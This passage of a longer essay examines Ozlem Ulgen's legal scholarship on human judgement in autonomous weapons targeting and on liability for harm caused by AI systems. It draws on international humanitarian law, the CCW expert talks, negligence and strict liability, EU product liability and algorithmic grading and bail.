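| 87(1) | Prevent and suppress breaches of the law | A commander must not order the use of a weapon knowing that it cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants |

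Article 57 is Ulgen's best evidence, because its wording plainly refers to people. Article 48 is weaker, since it places the duty on the "parties" to the conflict. Ulgen concedes that a state might therefore claim to meet this duty with advanced target recognition. She replies that this would be difficult in practice where civilians and soldiers mix, or where someone's status is unclear. Her reply depends on how well the machines perform, so better machines could weaken it.

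A law can give someone a duty without settling what tools they may use to carry it out. A commander may verify a target from a satellite photograph, so Ulgen has to explain why relying on a machine's assessment is different. The rule about doubt suggests an explanation. A programmer can set a weapon to presume that a person is a civilian whenever its confidence falls below 95 per cent. But someone chose that threshold before anyone had seen the person, and nobody has considered whether it is right for a man running out of a burning house with something in his hand. Ulgen requires human judgement both before and during deployment, and here it is exercised only before.

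### Releasing a loitering weapon over an area

Suppose an operator receives coordinates from targeting software and presses a button. The weapon then circles for an hour, searching for armed people to attack. The operator has never studied the area and knows nothing about who lives there. This clearly fails Ulgen's test, however carefully the engineers did their work, because the operator only switches the weapon on.

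Now suppose the operator spends the morning watching footage of the valley and confirms that the villagers have left. She restricts the weapon to armoured vehicles, limits it to forty minutes, watches its video feed and can call it off. When the crew of one vehicle climb out with their hands up, she sees them and aborts the attack. People have exercised judgement at both stages, which seems to be what Ulgen has in mind.

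But if the enemy jams the link, the weapon keeps acting on what the operator knew when she last had contact, and she can no longer monitor it or turn it off. A weapon designed to keep attacking after losing contact cannot meet the standard, though one that turns back might. This matters in practice because jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy.

Ulgen's standard doesn't settle whether the operator must approve each attack. She places much of the required judgement "prior to attack", which suggests that one careful decision could cover several vehicles. But she also says that human involvement in targeting is necessary to interpret behaviour, which suggests that someone has to look at each target. Her 2017 article may offer a way to reconcile the two. In it, she says that a weapon that can only destroy buildings need not consider a combatant's appearance or intentions, but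 one that can target people must reason about distinction and unnecessary suffering even in an uncomplicated area. On that basis, one decision might cover a row of empty bunkers but not a platoon of infantry. The vehicles are harder to classify because they have people inside. Ulgen does not draw this line herself, which makes her standard harder to apply.

### Ulgen's 2018 paper and the talks in 2026

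Ulgen had already written about these questions for the GGE in *Definition and Regulation of LAWS*, a 24-page paper dated 5 April 2018. She took part as an academic, not a government's expert. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the paper under her university's law school, beside papers from other academics and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Birmingham City University's own promotional account, *Promoting human dignity worldwide*, credits her with involvement in the drafting committees of the 2016 review conference, which set up the GGE.

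In her 2019 article, Ulgen restates and cites the paper's description of LAWS by their degree of autonomy, and its point that such weapons affect both how armies apply distinction, proportionality and precautions and who is responsible for breaches. In the same article, she recommends testing both the nature and the use of a new weapon against existing IHL, with human judgement throughout the weapon's life.

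The GGE on LAWS has changed its own description of these weapons. Its draft of December 2025 referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, while the report it adopted in September 2026 refers to components "operating together". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains why this may matter. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon under the old wording, because the battery can fire without it, but it might under the new wording. The group's chair said the meaning was essentially the same, but Sari doubts it. He points out that in a networked system the sensor that finds a target, the computer that confirms it and the launcher that fires may change from one attack to the next.

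Such a network would be a serious problem for Ulgen's continuum, because engineers and lawyers cannot fully assess a combination before deployment if it forms only during the fighting. They could test each component and the rules for connecting them, but the whole might still behave in ways nobody had examined.

The September description, like the earlier draft, covers systems that can attack without an operator intervening. Ulgen's standard leaves unsettled how much human judgement such attacks require. If a person must judge every target, a LAWS used in that way could never comply, and the standard amounts to a ban. If careful planning is enough, armies could use many of these weapons lawfully.

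In September 2025, government delegates were also still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Like Ulgen's standard, the phrase covers judgement as well as control. But "context-appropriate" lets the amount vary, and a navy could argue that a ship under missile attack has time for very little. Ulgen's demand for actual and effective judgement is firmer, though she doesn't say how much is enough.

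The ICRC's (2026) proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people depends less on what an operator is thinking. The ICRC would restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, rather than houses that soldiers are using. A lawyer could check much of this from a weapon's design and the orders for its use. Under the ban, the man outside the trench would also not have to make himself understood to a machine.

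States have made some progress towards a treaty. By September 2026, more than 70 supported the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the final text a sufficient foundation but said it did not fully reflect what the group had achieved.

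The November review conference left the question of a binding treaty open, and the experts do not report back until 2028. Until then, how much judgement an operator must exercise before releasing a weapon depends largely on how their army's lawyers interpret the existing rules.

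## Who answers for harm, from commanders to the makers of AI

An autonomous weapon may hit a school bus even if its operator exercises all the judgement Ulgen asks for. If the cause is a mistake an engineer made five years earlier, it isn't obvious who should answer for the deaths. Ulgen has looked for an answer in both the criminal law on military commanders and the civil law on negligence and dangerous products.

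### Can a commander answer for an engineer?

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes they did not order. A prosecutor has to prove that the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crimes, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or punish the perpetrators. The doctrine also applies to civilian superiors.

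Ulgen filed a ten-page paper, *Command Responsibility and LAWS*, with the GGE on 22 August 2018. She cites it in her 2019 article, where she treats command responsibility as evidence that the law of war depends on human agency. In the article's last sentence, she proposes an "expanded notion" of command responsibility, in which a commander's subordinates would include the designers, engineers, programmers and manufacturers who create and maintain a weapon.

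The proposal responds to the difficulty of holding anyone liable for a robot's attack. Human Rights Watch (2016) warned that nobody can punish a robot, that no human made its decision to attack, and that its programmers and manufacturers would probably escape liability. Command responsibility doesn't easily fill this gap. Rethinking SLIC, a project on secondary liability for international crimes, points out that the doctrine requires an underlying crime, and a robot can't commit one because it has no guilty mind. Ulgen's proposal would give the prosecutor a human subordinate, but an engineer who makes an honest mistake hasn't committed a war crime, so the underlying crime would still be missing.

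Suppose the engineer labelled photographs of school buses as troop carriers in 2021, and a brigade commander first used the drone in 2026. The commander had no reason to know about the labels unless somebody told her, and she couldn't have prevented a mistake made five years earlier. In 2003 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held, by a majority, that commanders are not liable even for crimes their subordinates committed before they took command. She also can't punish the engineer, who works for a private company. She can only stop using the drone and report the fault.

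Article 87 of Additional Protocol I extends a commander's duties to "other persons under their control". That could include a contractor who repairs drones at her base, but it could hardly include a programmer in another country who has no contact with her.

The proposal makes more sense for the official who runs the weapons programme. He can demand test results, withhold payment and have people removed from the project. If he learned that an engineer was deliberately training the drone to attack ambulances and did nothing, he would look much like a commander who ignores a massacre. Counting more people as subordinates changes little when the harm comes from an ordinary mistake.

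In a 2025 paper for HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, the philosopher Seumas Miller offers another way to hold engineers responsible. He argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, to be unpredictable are morally responsible for the harm, and that designers, manufacturers and operators with the same information share that responsibility. His argument does not require treating engineers as if they were under the commander's orders, but moral responsibility alone does not lead to a conviction or to compensation for victims.

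### States that review their own weapons

It would be better to find the mislabelled buses before the drone leaves the factory. The legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I could help, since it starts while a state is still studying or developing a weapon. A careful reviewer might run the drone on recordings of ordinary traffic and notice how it responds to buses.

Ulgen objects that this system of weapons reviews is "effectively a self-regulation model". Each state decides what counts as a weapon, need not show its reviews to anyone, and is not bound by another state's findings. She reports that the United States, which is outside the protocol but accepts a customary duty to review weapons, leaves "platforms" such as armed drones out of its definition. It may therefore review a missile but not the aircraft that carries it. She adds that a review doesn't settle whether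 anyone should introduce the technology into warfare at all.

Ulgen wants states to repeat their reviews as a weapon changes, and thinks this will probably need international monitoring or oversight. GIGA, a German research institute, goes further and calls reviews before deployment meaningless for systems that keep learning in use. That is too strong, because an army can freeze the software before the review and test it again after each update. But nobody outside the army can make it do so, which supports Ulgen's point about oversight.

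Ulgen doesn't say who the overseers would be or what they would see. Governments are unlikely to let rivals examine their targeting software, and inspectors who approve one version can't know what the army installs afterward. Governments would more easily agree to publish the review procedure, but that would reveal much less.

### Two routes through the courts

Someone can be liable for negligence without having committed a crime. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court allowed negligence claims to go ahead over the army's failure to provide equipment, including devices for tank crews to identify vehicles as friend or foe. The ministry had invoked combat immunity, which blocks negligence claims about the conduct of fighting, but the court held that it does not cover decisions made well before combat.

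In *Pre-deployment Common Law Duty of Care and Article 36 Obligations* (2017), Ulgen asks whether a similar duty could apply to developing, testing and buying autonomous weapons, and whether injured civilians could rely on it. She also considers duties on manufacturers and telecommunications companies. Such a duty suits the school bus case better than command responsibility does, because careless testing would be enough for liability and the defendant could afford to pay. But *Smith* concerned a government's duty to its own soldiers, and the children's families would probably be foreigners suing over a war.

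The other route is an emergency order from the International Court of Justice. In *"World Community Interest" Approach to Interim Measures on "Robot Weapons"* (2016), Ulgen imagines Pakistan asking the Court to halt American drone strikes while it considers a case. Her precedent is the Court's 1973 order telling France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand. She argues that drones cause irreparable injury to the people they kill and force everyone else beneath them to live in an "unendurable situation".

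Ulgen recognises some of the obstacles. The Court based its 1973 orders on the two countries' own territory and declined to rely on New Zealand's wider claims on behalf of the international community. She thinks that, of the countries the United States had struck, only Pakistan could plausibly establish jurisdiction, through a 1959 treaty on friendship and commerce. The Court now also asks whether the rights claimed are plausible, and *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* criticises it for applying its tests inconsistently. Even a successful request might achieve little, since France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974. The University of Nottingham lists a later note by Ulgen, from 2024, that introduces South Africa's request for provisional measures against Israel.

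### Why not hold the AI responsible?

In 2018, while helping to write technical standards for AI, Ulgen came across an odd entry in WordNet, a database that programmers use to give software a vocabulary. It listed "the white man's burden", Kipling's phrase for colonial rule, as a kind of obligation. She worried that a system built on this might come to treat obligation as one side imposing its will on the other. She doesn't show that any system did. (She later worked on a vocabulary of this kind herself, as a co-author of a 2023 paper on an IEEE standard for ethical robots.)

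She tells the story at the start of *A 'Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach' to Legal Responsibility for AI* (2021), her fullest account of who should answer for AI outside war. She borrows three positions from the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo. The first is that existing law is enough. The second, which Pagallo calls "new weak responsibility", is that the law needs new duties and penalties, but only for humans. The third, "new strong responsibility", would make AI systems legal persons that answer for themselves.

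Ulgen takes the middle position and gives three reasons against legal personality for AI systems. First, law is about human conduct, and even a company can act only through the people who work in it and represent it. Second, AI systems are not moral agents, as she had argued in 2017. Third, humans design, develop and deploy every system, so there is always an existing person or company to hold responsible. She adds that a sanction would have no effect on a machine, because nobody can wrong or harm it.

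These are reasons not to treat an AI as a moral equal, but some proposals are more modest. An AI could be a legal person only in the sense that it owns a fund to pay its victims, as a company can own assets without having a conscience. People could represent it in court, as they do for companies. According to *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025), the European Parliament's legal affairs committee raised the idea of legal personhood for robots, but the idea never reached the European Commission's agenda.

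Ulgen's third reason is the best reply. If a manufacturer has to put up the money anyway, the law can make it pay directly. Britain did something similar with self-driving cars in 2018, when Parliament required insurers to compensate victims first and let the insurers recover the money from whoever was at fault. Making an AI system a separate legal person could leave victims worse off if its makers gave it too little money and kept the profits.

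### Duties before the harm, payment after it

Ulgen also uses the legal theorist Peter Cane's distinction between historic responsibility, which is about who must answer for what has already happened, and prospective responsibility, which is about duties set in advance. She thinks prospective responsibility has more potential for AI because it can prevent harm. For example, a designer might have a duty to make a drone abort its task if it loses its connection.

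She then compares three models of liability. A precautionary model restricts or forbids a use when the potential harm is serious, even if the science is uncertain. A permissive model lets developers do as they like and leaves society to bear the harm. A strict liability model makes those who profit from a system pay for the harm it causes, whether or not they were careless.

Ulgen rejects the permissive model and combines the others. Before release, the precautionary model gives engineers and manufacturers duties, including a risk assessment that may keep the product off the market. If harm still occurs, manufacturers, operators or owners pay under strict liability. The duties have five elements:

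- **Human wants, needs and values.** Developers put these ahead of technical performance. Harm to someone's body, mind or privacy ranks first, followed by risks to how society functions.
- **User awareness.** People know before, during and after use that they are dealing with an AI system, what it is for and what happens to their data.
- **Protection of rights.** These include privacy, free expression and the right to contest an automated decision.
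- **AI's limitations.** Developers disclose them and keep systems out of places where they are likely to cause harm.
- **Non-deterministic influences.** The system takes account of things that don't reduce to yes or no, such as personal circumstances, or a human decides instead.

Suppose a driverless shuttle hits a woman in a wheelchair.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Who had a duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
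| Design | An engineer requires the shuttle to detect people only if they are standing or walking | The engineer, who should have thought about everyone the shuttle might meet |
| Development | A tester reports that it misses wheelchairs at dusk, and a manager releases it with a warning in the manual | The manager and the manufacturer, who should have fixed the fault or held the shuttle back |
| Deployment | A bus company ignores the warning and runs it past a hospital on winter evenings | The bus company, which should have respected the limit |

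User awareness would not have helped this woman, who never used the shuttle, but the duties on safety and limitations could have saved her. Under strict liability, she wouldn't have to work out whose mistake mattered most. Ulgen also invokes joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from one responsible party, who can then recover the others' shares from them.

In another version of the case, nobody was careless, and the shuttle taught itself over thousands of trips that low, slow objects are usually litter. Ulgen argues that releasing a system known to learn unpredictably can itself be negligent. She also suggests *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence when no other explanation seems possible. But here the shuttle's learning is another explanation. And if releasing any unpredictable system is negligent,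 negligence effectively becomes strict liability, so it would be simpler to use strict liability openly.

### Many contributors and high costs

Custers and colleagues identify one gap in which several parties might be liable but all escape liability by blaming each other, and a second in which the nearest human operator takes the blame. They also doubt that development, deployment and use are clearly separate stages. If the bus company sends its driving data back to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer uses it to retrain the shuttle, the bus company is helping to develop the product it operates.

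Ulgen's approach can handle this if duties depend on what people did rather than on the stage they worked on. It is less clear how she would divide liability. Custers and colleagues suggest presuming that everyone involved is liable unless they can prove they owed no duty of care. They would also allow partial liability, so someone might have to report a fault but not fix it. That would fit the tester, who reported the fault.

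Ulgen has continued to work on the operator's position. Ulgen submitted evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems in April 2023, and leads ROUTE, a project on responsibility for split-second decisions that humans and AI make together. For example, a safety driver who has half a second to grab the wheel could easily be blamed unfairly.

Critics of strict liability usually complain that it will drive companies away. Ulgen accepts that it "seems onerous" and suggests limiting it to systems that operate in public spaces and could cause significant harm, such as self-driving cars and drones. She replies that people won't adopt a technology if they fear harm without a remedy. In discussing self-driving cars, she cites a 2016 study in which most people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians, but didn't want to buy one. That study concerns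 what a car should do in a crash, not who pays afterwards, so it gives little support to her claim about remedies. Her objection to the permissive model is a better argument. If the manufacturer doesn't pay for the accident, the woman in the wheelchair bears the cost, even though she never stood to profit from the shuttle.

European law has moved some way towards Ulgen's position. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of fault, and a court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. That presumption achieves much of what Ulgen wanted from *res ipsa loquitur*.

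The directive is narrower than her proposal. It applies only to defective products, whereas she considers making the manufacturer or operator liable for "any harm". Unless a country opts out, manufacturers also have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence might matter for the shuttle that taught itself. The directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a student could not use it to claim for an unfair exam grade. The European Commission proposed separate rules for fault-based claims involving AI but abandoned them in 2025.

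### Exam grades and bail

That student is among those Ulgen has in mind in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, where she applies her idea of dignity to civilian life. When school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of Covid-19, authorities in Britain and elsewhere used algorithms to calculate grades, partly from past results. Ulgen calls this "immoral and reckless" because it reduced students to statistics. Norway's data protection authority objected on legal grounds. It claimed that the International Baccalaureate's grading was unfair and inaccurate, and asked the organisation to correct the grades.

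Even if the algorithm was right on average, it could fail to respect a student's dignity. A brilliant student at a school with poor past results could get a lower grade because of how earlier students had done, with no chance to show what she could do. The objection is clearer than in the case of the sentry, because having someone read her work was a familiar alternative that harmed nobody.

Bail is less clear. Some American judges use an algorithm's risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The Pretrial Justice Institute had recommended these tools as a replacement for cash bail, but withdrew its support in 2020 because they perpetuated racial inequality. Ulgen adds that people tend to favour a machine's answer over their own judgement, so a judge who formally makes the decision may not really be making it. Both are good reasons to distrust the scores, but judges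 can be biased without them, and cash bail keeps poor defendants in jail because they can't pay. Dignity requires a person to consider the defendant as an individual, but that person may still treat the defendant unfairly.

Ulgen gives an example of the judgement she wants to protect. An official swears that a country's prisons meet a list of humane standards, so a defendant sent there will be safe. She says an algorithm could recite the same list, but someone has to find out how this prison would treat this defendant. The official, though human, has done no better than the algorithm.

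Ulgen asks for laws that require developers to tell people when a system is making a decision about them, explain the decision, and let them contest it or choose a human instead. She also wants carmakers to disclose before a sale whom their cars will protect in an unavoidable crash. Where a human reviewer would probably just approve the machine's answer, she thinks it may be better not to use the machine. European data protection law, which she cites throughout, already provides for much of this on paper. The right to choose a human is less useful to people who can't safely refuse the machine, and a defendant in a cell may not feel able to refuse.
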